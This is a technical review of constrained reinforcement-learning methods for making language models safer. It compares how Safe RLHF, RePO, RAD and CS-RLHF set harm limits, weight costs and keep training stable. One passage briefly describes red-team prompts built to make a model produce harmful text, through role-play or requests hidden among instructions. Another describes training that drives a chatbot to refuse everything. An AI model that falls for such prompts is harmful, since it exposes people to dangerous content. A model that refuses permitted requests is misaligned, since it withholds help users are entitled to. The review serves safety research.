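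*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that the pairwise term can push a safe response's cost above zero merely because the other responses to the prompt are safer. It argues that k responses produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. However, the loss above uses both labels in every pair, so it counts each label k − 1 times. Suppose every response to a prompt is safe and the model can score each one freely. If the highest cost reached zero, each comparison would push it up with a gradient of at most one half, while each use of its label would push it down with a gradient of one half, so it would settle below zero. A real network cannot score each response freely, because the same parameters score all of them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports harmless replies with positive costs, including 0.80 for one that advised calling a locksmith, but this does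 not show that the pairwise term caused the errors.

An alternative is to drop the comparisons and train a classifier on the safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues tried this, using the classifier's raw output as the cost, and found that it improved harmlessness much less than the combined model did, with GPT-4 as the judge. One likely reason is that classifier training does not reward scoring the less harmful of two unsafe responses lower, so partial improvements do little to reduce the policy's cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* still uses a classifier, trained on 2,500 labelled responses, and converts its output to a score between 0 and 1. The resulting policy had a 59% win rate against Safe RLHF when people judged harmlessness. But the paper also changed the labelling rule and the way training penalises cost, so the result does not show which kind of cost model is better.

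### What the limit can apply to

Once each response has a cost, a constraint can take several forms, which differ in what can offset a harmful response.

| Constraint | Requirement | What can offset a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Every response | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for all prompts x and responses y | Nothing |
| Each prompt | Average cost of responses to x is at most d, for every x | Safer responses to the same prompt |
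| Average | Average cost over prompts and responses is at most d | Safer responses to any prompt |
| Violation rate | Share of responses with C > 0 is at most ε | Other harmless responses, but extremely low costs earn no extra credit |
| Tail | Average cost of the worst tenth is at most d | Less costly responses within the worst tenth |

Dai and colleagues began with the strictest form of the constraint, which allows no harmful responses, but trained with a limit on the average cost. A language model that samples its words gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so a single harmful sequence breaks the strict constraint. The average cost is easier to use because engineers can estimate it from a batch of responses, and its gradient has the same form as that of the average reward.

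A constraint on each prompt would be a compromise, but it would need a separate multiplier for every prompt. With tens of thousands of prompts, each multiplier would depend on the few samples drawn for its prompt.

The adjustable limit on the average cost controls the probability of harmful responses only indirectly, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to control that probability. Suppose the limit is −3 and the policy gives two responses equally often, one with a cost of 4 and the other with a cost of −10. The average is −3, so the policy meets the limit even though half of its responses are harmful. If harmful responses have a cost of 4 and safe ones have a cost of −s, the largest share of harmful responses that the limit allows is (s − 3)/(s + 4). That is 50% when s is 10 and 71% when s is 20. A policy can therefore give more harmful responses and still meet the limit if its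 safe responses score as even safer, which may not benefit anyone.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost even when many of its responses are unsafe, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it with a set of prompts on which the language model Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with an average limit of zero did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit. An average limit does not always leave this much harm. Human evaluators labelled 2.45% of the responses from Dai and colleagues' model as harmful after three rounds of training, the last two with a limit of −3.

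### Penalising each violation

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The policy maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ·E[max(0, C)]

For the responses with costs of 4 and −10, the penalised costs are 4 and 0, with an average of 2. Lowering the safe response's cost to −20 would leave this average unchanged. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead averages the costs before comparing the result with the limit, so with a limit of zero, these two responses would incur no penalty.

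In each round, RePO samples a batch of responses and treats those with a cost above zero as unsafe. It runs ordinary PPO on the reward alone for the safe responses. For the unsafe ones, it uses the combined advantage (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ), which Safe RLHF uses for the whole batch. It then raises λ in proportion to the average of max(0, C).

Since that average cannot be negative, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues note that the usual theory of multipliers may not apply to a constraint this strict, because the theory assumes that some policy does better than the limit requires. They therefore treat λ as a growing penalty and cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B. If λ reaches the cap, RePO applies a fixed weight to the cost of each violation, and the choice of cap influences the result.

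The table gives their results. The change in reward is relative to the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
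| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF version of Llama, low-cost responses clearly compensated for high-cost ones. Its average cost was almost 7 points below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its responses had positive costs. The cost model used to calculate these shares also supplied the training costs, which favours every trained policy. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, also rated RePO safer. Most of the prompts in that test came from other datasets, and a response needed more than 5 out of 10 to pass.

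RePO appears to have little downside. It uses the same reward model, cost model and pair of critics as Safe RLHF, and the reward rose slightly for both starting models. However, the comparison isolates the effect of the rectified penalty less well than Peng and colleagues suggest. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had trained and published. For Llama, they trained both versions but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high. They also multiplied RePO's reward term by 0.05, a setting they do not list for Safe RLHF. A smaller reward term gives cost more weight on unsafe responses, so it may explain part of the gain in safety.

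Rectification also makes errors in the cost model more damaging. When the limit applies to the average cost, a harmless response wrongly given a cost of 0.80 hardly matters if the other responses score well below zero. RePO penalises that response regardless, and may teach the policy to avoid harmless topics that the cost model scores as harmful.

### Constraining the distribution of costs

Another response to compensation is to constrain more than the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be at or below the reference policy's at every percentile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Its median response, worst tenth and worst hundredth would then all be at least as safe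 as the reference policy's.

Dominance either holds or fails, which gives an optimiser little to work with, so the method, called RAD, uses a graded measure instead. If Q(q) is the cost below which a share q of responses fall, RAD requires

∫ w(q)·max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

The integral sums the improvement over the reference policy at every percentile, weighted by w(q). The number κ is the improvement the designer requires. In the invented example below, each policy gives four equally likely responses, sorted by cost.

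| Policy | Lowest cost | Second | Third | Highest cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 | −10 |
| B | −36 | −12 | 2 | 9 | −9.25 |

With equal weights and κ = 10, policies A and B both satisfy the constraint. Policy A improves by 10 at every position. Policy B improves by 30 and 10 at the two safest positions, stays the same at the third, and gets worse by 3 at the harmful end. The formula counts that decline as zero, so B's average improvement is also 10, even though its worst response is more harmful than the reference policy's.

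An ordinary limit of −10 on the average would reject B. Any policy that lowers the average cost by κ also satisfies RAD with equal weights, because ignoring the percentiles that got worse can only raise the total improvement. The equal-weight version is therefore weaker than the average limit it is meant to improve on. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk depends on the new policy not being worse at any percentile. They expect this to roughly hold by the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce it.

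Unequal weights are more useful. If all the weight is on the costliest tenth of responses, the constraint applies to their average cost, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, putting all the weight on the costliest quarter gives B zero improvement, so it fails, while A still passes. Other versions give every response some weight, but give more to the more harmful ones.

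To train with this constraint, Chittepu and colleagues use optimal transport, which finds the way of moving one distribution onto another that minimises a total penalty. Here, moving a unit of probability from a cost of x under the new policy to a cost of y under the reference policy incurs a penalty of max(0, y − x). Matching the lowest cost with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on minimises the total, which then equals the equal-weight integral above. Sorting would give the same number, but the transport version has a smooth approximation. Adding a small entropy term spreads each unit over several destinations, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the resulting plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until they have the right sums. The gradient of the total penalty then measures how much each percentile matters. Every response gets its reward plus a bonus for each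 percentile of the current cost distribution that its cost does not exceed.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, and the results were averaged over three runs. Since the reference policy had an average cost of about 0, Chittepu and colleagues set the limit for Safe RLHF to −10 to match κ = 10. They also tested the policies on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, using GPT-4o-mini to choose the less harmful of two responses or call a tie.

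| Method | Share of safe responses | Reward compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | Similar | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88% ± 10 | Lower | 39.6% and 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | Lower | 34.2% and 28.9% |
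| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | Similar | 30.4% and 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | Similar | 28.0% and 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights (from insurance pricing) | 96% | Similar | 24.7% and 25.5% |

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but the versions with equal weights and with the 90th percentile alone produced fewer. The result for equal weights is unsurprising because that constraint is weak. The versions that emphasise high costs did better, by one to four percentage points. CVaR had the highest share of safe responses but lost some helpfulness, and its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Power and exponential weights look like the best compromise, although many of the HarmBench differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

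RAD ran on two graphics processors, while Safe RLHF needed four. RAD needs fewer because it replaces PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler update that needs no critic and could also be used with a limit on the average cost. Because the two methods differ in their update as well as their constraint, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the constraint. A tail constraint also needs more samples, since the worst tenth of 64 responses contains only six. Chittepu and colleagues pool the responses from all processors before computing percentiles, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

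### Limiting the rate of harm

The most direct way to stop very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones is to replace the cost with an indicator that is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The average cost is then the share of harmful responses, and a limit of 0.05 means that at most 5% may be harmful. For the responses with costs of 4 and −10, the average indicator is 0.5, ten times this limit. PPO with a multiplier can use the indicator without modification, because it requires only the value of the cost, not its derivative with respect to the text.

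However, an indicator ignores severity. A response just over the boundary counts as much as detailed instructions for a weapon, and making those instructions vaguer does not reduce the cost until the response becomes harmless. The estimated rate of harmful responses is also noisy, as with any sparse cost. If the true rate is 5%, the rate measured in a batch of 128 responses has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points.

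A probability between 0 and 1, like the classifier score in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, is a softer version. If the probabilities are accurate, their average is the expected share of harmful responses. Safe responses can still compensate for harmful ones, but much less. With a limit of 0.05, a response that scores 0.98 needs at least 19 others with scores near zero to offset it, whereas on the unbounded scale a single response with a cost of −10 could be enough. But the scale flattens at both ends. Reducing the classifier's raw output from 8 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, so training provides little pressure to make very harmful responses less harmful. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Chittepu and colleagues tested a rate limit, so their experiments do not show how much it would reduce helpfulness.

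### Choosing the number

Dai and colleagues set a limit of 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two. A limit of 0 still permits harm, because it only requires the average cost to be no higher than the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. A limit of −3 corresponds to a 4.7% probability of harm if every response has that cost, but the probability can be much higher if costs vary. For example, two responses with costs of 4 and −10 also average −3, and their probabilities of harm are 98% and 0.005%, which average 49%.

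Even the figure of 4.7% assumes that the scale is calibrated, so that annotators would label 4.7% of the responses with a cost of −3 as unsafe. The loss does not guarantee this, because the pairwise term also affects the spread of the costs. Dai and colleagues refitted their cost model in every round, and from the second round on they added a small penalty on squared costs, which pulls scores towards zero. A limit of −3 may therefore not be equally strict in rounds two and three. If a new cost model halved every score, the costs of 4 and −10 would become 2 and −5. Their average would rise from −3 to −1.5, so the same two responses would exceed the limit.

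Stretching or shrinking the scale does not affect a limit of exactly zero, but shifting it does. RAD, by contrast, compares costs with those of a reference policy, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score doubles the measured improvement and makes κ easier to reach. The paper does not make clear whether its cost model has a meaningful zero. It describes a loss with only the pairwise term, but also states that it follows Dai and colleagues' procedure, which includes classification. If there was no classification term, the boundary it uses to calculate shares of safe responses is arbitrary.

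Engineers can correct the scale with held-out labelled responses. A standard method, Platt scaling, finds the numbers a and b for which σ(aC + b) best predicts the labels. Engineers can then state the limit as a probability and convert it to the cost model's scale again whenever that model changes. This works only if the trained policy's responses resemble the ones used for the correction.

The mix of prompts matters as much as the scale. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless requests, such as for recipes, and their answers have a cost of −10. A limit of −3 on the average cost then allows the answers to all other prompts to average 4. If harmless requests make up 80% of the prompts, the rest can average 25. Adding recipe requests to the training set would therefore loosen the limit on answers to dangerous questions. Dai and colleagues changed their mix between rounds, partly by adding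 prompts that had provoked harmful responses. A separate limit for safety-related prompts, with its own multiplier, would prevent low costs on harmless prompts from offsetting high costs on safety-related ones.

### Recognising an impossible limit

A designer can also set a limit that no policy can meet. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which applies constraints to a model without retraining it, rules this out by requiring that some policy have an average cost strictly below the limit. The paper also proves that as the multiplier increases, the average cost of the best policy for that multiplier never rises. Without a cap on the multiplier, however, a finite value that solves the problem may not exist.

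An impossible limit therefore makes the multiplier grow without end. In the earlier example with a full and a guarded answer, the guarded answer had a cost of 1, so no mixture of the two can meet a limit of 0.5. Even if the policy always gives the guarded answer, the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, and a step size of 0.5 raises the multiplier by 0.25 every round. Under the usual division by 1 + λ, the reward's share of the update shrinks to 6% when λ is 15 and to about 1% when λ is 80. Training then works almost exclusively to lower the cost, and a chatbot may end up refusing everything.

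The typical sign of an impossible limit in a training log is a multiplier that keeps rising, or stays at its cap, while the average cost has levelled off above the limit. If the cost is still falling, the limit may be achievable and the training just slow. A high KL penalty or a low learning rate can produce a similar pattern, because both keep the policy close to where it started.

Before training, engineers can roughly check whether the cost limit can be met. For each prompt, they sample, say, 16 responses from the starting model and keep the one with the lowest cost, then average these lowest costs over all prompts. If the average is below the limit, the limit can be met by generating 16 responses to each prompt and returning the one with the lowest cost. If the average is above the limit, the check is inconclusive, because training can make the model often give responses that the starting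 model gives less than once in 16 attempts.

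## Updating the model and the weight on harm together

Given a cost model and a limit, training has to improve the policy and find the right multiplier at the same time. The multiplier affects which responses score best, but it also depends on the average cost, which changes with the policy. Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, is the usual starting point for language models.

### One update, step by step

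An update begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates two responses of up to 512 tokens for each prompt, sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common than usual. The reward model and the cost model then each give every finished response one score, which training assigns to the last token.

Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, distribute these scores among the earlier tokens. If the predicted cost jumps after a token, that token gets a positive cost advantage. Safe RLHF uses generalised advantage estimation, a standard formula that combines such changes over later tokens.

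Dai and colleagues update the policy with PPO, using the combined advantage (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ). They also add a supervised loss on the 52,000 example answers they used to train their starting model, to stop the policy from forgetting them.

Their printed loss clips the two advantages separately and takes the smaller value for each, which is correct for reward but backwards for cost. Suppose a token has a cost advantage of 2 and the clip range is 0.1, as in their experiments. If an update has made the token 20% more likely, the smaller value is 2.2, a constant with no gradient, so training stops correcting the mistake. If the token is already 20% less likely, the smaller value is 1.6, which still varies with the policy, so clipping does not stop training from pushing the token down further. Taking the larger value for cost fixes this, as does combining the advantages first and clipping the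 result once.

Ordinary RLHF with PPO keeps four networks in memory. The constraint adds a cost model and a cost critic.

| Network | Purpose | Changes during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores helpfulness | No |
| Cost model | Scores harm | No |
| Reward critic | Predicts reward from each token | Yes |
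| Cost critic | Predicts cost from each token | Yes |

If each of the six networks has seven billion parameters, their weights take 84 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The three networks in training need much more memory, because the usual optimiser, Adam, stores several extra numbers for each parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter for those three, the total for all six is about 380 gigabytes, compared with about 250 for ordinary RLHF.

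### Keeping the KL penalty steady

Dividing by 1 + λ would shrink the KL penalty as the multiplier rises if the penalty were part of the reward alone. A policy over its limit would then be freer to drift from the reference model. Dai and colleagues avoid this by subtracting half of the penalty from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. If k is the log of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the combined score is

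[(r − βk/2) − λ(c + βk/2)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − βk/2

The factor 1 + λ cancels in the last term, so the multiplier does not affect the penalty's weight. For a response with reward 3, cost 1 and k = 2, and with β = 0.1 as in the experiments, the full penalty is 0.2. Half is subtracted from the reward and half is added to the cost, giving an adjusted reward of 2.9 and an adjusted cost of 1.1. The combined score is 0.9 when λ is 1 and −0.1 when λ is 3, and the penalty contributes −0.1 in both cases. If the whole penalty were subtracted from the reward, its contribution would shrink from −0.1 to −0.05 as λ rose from 1 to 3.

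The penalty's share of the update is constant, but its weight relative to the reward rises with the multiplier because the reward's share shrinks. When λ goes from 1 to 3, a point of reward counts for half as much while the penalty stays the same.

### How the multiplier moves

Safe RLHF adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier above zero:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(C − d)

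Here α is the learning rate for the multiplier, C is a moving average of the cost model's scores and d is the limit. The extra factor of λ comes from differentiating λ(C − d) with respect to ln λ. C leaves out the KL penalty, so drift from the reference model does not count as harm.

Suppose the rate is 0.04, the multiplier is 1, the limit is −3 and the average cost is −1. The excess is 2, so the multiplier's logarithm rises from 0 to 0.08 and the multiplier becomes 1.083. If the excess is still 2 at the next step, the logarithm rises by 0.04 × 1.083 × 2 and the multiplier becomes 1.181.

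These steps grow with the multiplier. If the excess stays at 2, the multiplier is about 4 after ten updates and above 60 after fourteen, so a run needs a cap on the multiplier. A small multiplier grows too slowly. Suppose λ has fallen to 0.1 during a long safe period and the cost then rises to 2 above the limit. The logarithmic rule takes more than a hundred updates to bring λ back to 1, whereas the plain rule, λ ← λ + 0.04 × excess, takes twelve.

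The moving average adds its own delay. If it covers ten batches and the cost jumps from 3 below the limit to 1 above it, the average stays below the limit for the first seven batches at the higher cost, and the multiplier keeps falling. But averaging also reduces the noise in sparse harm scores.

### What three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran the whole procedure three times, collecting new judgements and fitting new reward and cost models in each round.

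| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy and reference model | Alpaca-7B | Result of round 1 | Result of round 2 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| New prompts from red-teaming | No | Yes | Yes |

Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the current model by looking for prompts that made it produce harmful text. They asked it to role-play, asked for the advantages of a harmful policy, or hid the harmful request among several instructions. Another kind of failure came from the training itself. The round 1 model declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then compared several. Dai and colleagues describe such answers as an intermediate state on the way to being both helpful and harmless.

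Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the team's evaluation set as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also had higher Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons. Its helpfulness rating was 364 points above Alpaca-7B's according to human judges and 245 points above according to GPT-4. Its harmlessness rating was 238 points higher according to human judges and 268 points higher according to GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points corresponds to winning 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 points to winning 80%.

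The drop in harmful responses is large enough to hold up despite most doubts about measurement, but the evaluation set resembled the training data. It included prompts written for the project's 14 harm categories and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, while training used other prompts from the same phases. The 2.45% rate of harmful responses on this set therefore does not predict the rate on new kinds of attack.

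The KL penalty also restarted from zero in each round, because the previous round's model became the new reference. It limited how far the policy moved within a round but not how far the final model moved from Alpaca-7B.

### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier by training policies on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF.

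This result is surprising, since a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should in principle lead to much the same policy. An adjustable multiplier could do better if changing the weight during training helps, for example by letting the policy become helpful first and safe later. Dai and colleagues could have tested this by fixing the weight at the multiplier's final or average value. They tried no fixed weight between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a good one may lie in one of those gaps.

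The fixed-weight runs may also have scaled the training signal differently from Safe RLHF, because their formula does not divide by 1 + ν. If the code followed the formula, a weight of 100 made the signal about a hundred times as large but left the KL penalty at its usual size. Policies with high weights would then have been able to drift much further from the reference model than Safe RLHF's policy, which could explain some of their poor results.

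Dai and colleagues do not state which round the comparison comes from. If all the policies came from the first round, the comparison at least used the same data, but it would offer no evidence about the fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, because the later rounds also introduced red-team prompts, new judgements, refitted models and a stricter limit. Nobody trained a fixed-weight policy for three rounds on the same data. The experiment supports the modest claim that Safe RLHF beat policies trained with seven untuned weights.

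OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, are a more careful version of the weighted sum. Engineers describe desired and undesired behaviour in short statements about a response, such as "contains an apology" or "includes disallowed content". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given response. A linear formula weights these estimates, and training adds the result to the score from an ordinary reward model. Before reinforcement learning, the engineers fit the weights to example responses so that the combined score ranks good responses above bad ones.

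Suppose the reward model gives a dangerous answer 4 and a polite refusal 1. A weight of −6 on disallowed content lowers the dangerous answer's score to −2, below the refusal's. The method still sets no limit on harm, and its weights, like any fixed weights, need refitting when the reward model's scale changes. But refitting a few weights takes much less compute than training the policy once for every candidate set of weights.

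### Extending the method to images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the constrained approach to models that take images as well as text. An image can make a harmless question harmful. One such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gave unsafe responses to 3.6% of the test prompts when given only the text and to 27.6% when also given the images, as judged by GPT-4o.

Judging harm was harder with images, because annotators looked at different parts of a picture and disagreed on whether a response was safe. The team therefore graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. A separate filter model trained on these grades wrongly flagged 20% of harmless content, compared with 47% for a version trained only on safe and unsafe labels. This suggests that the grades carry useful information, though the comparison tested the filter and not the cost model.

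Ji and colleagues report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. They also found training highly unstable and had trouble identifying the cause. When performance stopped improving, they could not tell whether the problem lay in the preference data, the training settings or constrained optimisation itself. They introduced a "budget bound" to reduce the instability.

### How instability shows in the training curves

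Oscillation is the easiest failure to see. Cost and the multiplier rise and fall in waves, and the multiplier peaks as cost falls back to the limit. Reward usually drops around that peak because training is mostly weighted towards reducing cost.

When the multiplier is slow to adjust, the cost instead crosses the limit and stays above it while the multiplier is flat or still falling. With Safe RLHF's rule, this is most likely after a long safe period, when the multiplier is small and the moving average still contains old, low costs. Plotting each batch's raw cost next to the average shows the delay.

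A failure of the last iterate, the policy at the moment training stops, is harder to notice. In the two-answer example from the first section, the limit on average cost was 1.5 and the multiplier oscillated around 1. In the long run, the policy gives mostly full answers in two out of seven rounds, with an average cost of 2.5, and mostly guarded answers in the other five, with an average cost of 1.1. The average across all seven rounds is exactly 1.5, so a smoothed cost curve stays at the limit even though no single round has that cost. If training stops in one of the two high-cost rounds, the released model exceeds the limit by 1.0.

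In theory, developers could recover the average by saving the policy from every round and picking one at random for each prompt, but they would have to store and serve several versions of a large model.

### Predicting the next move

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, aim to make the last policy reliable. They attribute the oscillation to the structure of the problem. When the policy and the multiplier are each updated using the other's previous value, they can circle the solution instead of approaching it.

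The smallest example has one prompt and two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The limit allows the rewarded answer in at most 30% of responses. The reference policy already gives that answer 30% of the time, so it is the best policy, and the matching multiplier is 1. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, ordinary updates never converge, despite the KL penalty.

In a calculation close to the solution, updating the multiplier with the policy's cost from before the latest policy update increases the distance from the solution by about 2% per update. The distance shrinks by about 1.5% per update if the multiplier uses the cost from after the policy update instead. Safe RLHF's printed rule uses the earlier cost, and its moving average includes even older costs.

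Li and colleagues' remedy is an optimistic update, which uses a prediction of the next step. The full method keeps predicted and actual versions of both the policy and the multiplier. It forms the predictions from the previous round's results, then updates the actual policy using the predicted multiplier and the actual multiplier using the predicted policy's costs.

For their language-model experiment, they used a simpler version with ordinary PPO for the policy. Only the multiplier's update changes, with the excess cost g replaced by

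2g_now − g_previous = g_now + (g_now − g_previous)

In its second form, the rule adds the latest change in the excess to the current excess. In the earlier example of three batches with costs 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 above the limit, the plain rule gave multipliers of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.55. If the first step is a plain one, the optimistic rule gives 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, so the multiplier is already falling as the cost nears the limit. The experiment applied the correction to the logarithm of the multiplier, but the effect is similar. Over many batches, the corrections add up to a running total of the excess plus a term proportional to the current excess. The method is therefore closely related to the PID-controlled multiplier and to e-COP's damping.

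The optimistic method adds a proof that the last iterate (the final policy and multiplier) approaches the solution. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that all scores have a fixed bound, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. Under these assumptions, a measure of the policy and multiplier's combined distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update.

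This proof assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses. For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove only that the last policy reaches a neighbourhood of the best one. The size of that neighbourhood depends on errors in the updates and on the probability of the least likely response, which is tiny for language models. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that probability is below 10⁻²³⁰⁰ for 512-token responses. The proof also covers the full method with natural-gradient updates, which use the Fisher matrix, not the PPO version they tested.

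The test used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had published. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was at least twelve times as high. With these step sizes, the optimistic version satisfied the constraint with competitive reward, and the ordinary version ended up less safe. The evaluation used the same two models that guided training, so it is better evidence of stability than of actual harm. It also doesn't show whether optimism helps at normal step sizes or works better than a PID controller.

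### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty removes the oscillation by removing the multiplier. CS-RLHF, the method proposed in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which its developers revised in June 2026, maximises

E[r] − κ·max(0, E[c] − d)

with the penalty weight κ set to 20. When the average cost of a batch is above the limit, the update includes the cost gradient at full weight. Otherwise it ignores cost completely. This is essentially P3O's penalty applied to a language model.

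The switch behaves somewhat like a multiplier. If the constrained problem needs a multiplier of 1, the policy can settle roughly where 5% of batches exceed the limit, because a weight of 20 applied to one batch in twenty averages 1. The policy's true average cost is then about 1.6 standard errors below the limit, so noisier batches produce a more cautious policy. A fixed penalty avoids the slow swings of a multiplier, but updates alternate abruptly between increasing reward and reducing cost.

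The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards lie between −R and R, and κ is at least R/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective is supposed to exceed the limit by no more than ε. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative reward, which is not one of the theorem's stated conditions. Without this assumption, κ has to be at least 2R/ε.

Even the original version guarantees little at the weight used in the experiments, which clip scores at 50. If R is 50, a weight of 20 guarantees only that the excess is at most 2.5, while the cost always lies between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 at that weight would require rewards no larger than 1. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which PPO may not find.

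The listed limits of −0.4 and −0.5 are also puzzling, because a cost between 0 and 1 can never average less than zero. Taken literally, they mean that the penalty is always on and the method is a plain weighted sum. Safe RLHF's notation adds the limit, d, to the cost instead of subtracting it, which would make the limits 0.4 and 0.5. Those limits are loose, because if a well-calibrated score averages 0.4, 40% of responses are harmful.

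CS-RLHF's cost model accounts for much of the improvement. This classifier starts from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and training changes only its last six layers and a new output layer. Its training examples include harmless responses that contain alarming words, such as educational answers about hacking. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes such cases with harmful requests, the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96 on responses from two policies, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

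A second test suggests that the gap comes partly from a difference in set-up. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that the older cost model classified only 578 correctly and labelled 422 of the 466 safe responses unsafe. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 84.54% and 95.62% for their cost models. A different model version, input format or decision threshold might explain why the two papers disagree so strongly about the same kind of data, but reliance on keywords would not.

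In the most informative experiment, the team trained four policies, one for each combination of cost model and training rule. Human evaluators judged the responses to the team's own prompts and to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, also scored the JailbreakBench responses.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench | Safe by WildGuard, JailbreakBench |
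|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points and the cost model alone by 14. Together they raised it by 34.5 points, well beyond the uncertainty from using 200 prompts. WildGuard's agreement makes it unlikely that the evaluators were biased towards the new method.

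The scale of the cost may explain part of the large combined effect. When the cost lies between 0 and 1, an adjusted multiplier changes slowly. If the excess is 0.5 and the run keeps Safe RLHF's starting multiplier of 1 and learning rate of 0.04, the first update raises the multiplier by only 2%, and reaching a weight of 20 would take about fifty updates. The policy with the new cost model and an adjusted multiplier may therefore have trained with too little weight on harm for much of the run. A fair test would tune the multiplier's learning rate for the new scale.

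The fixed weight also needed tuning. When the team let the weight vary between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe responses to attacks became safe. At a fixed weight of 30, every response met the safety threshold, but many became much less helpful. The team tried several values and chose 20 as a compromise, which is the kind of search an adjustable multiplier is meant to replace.

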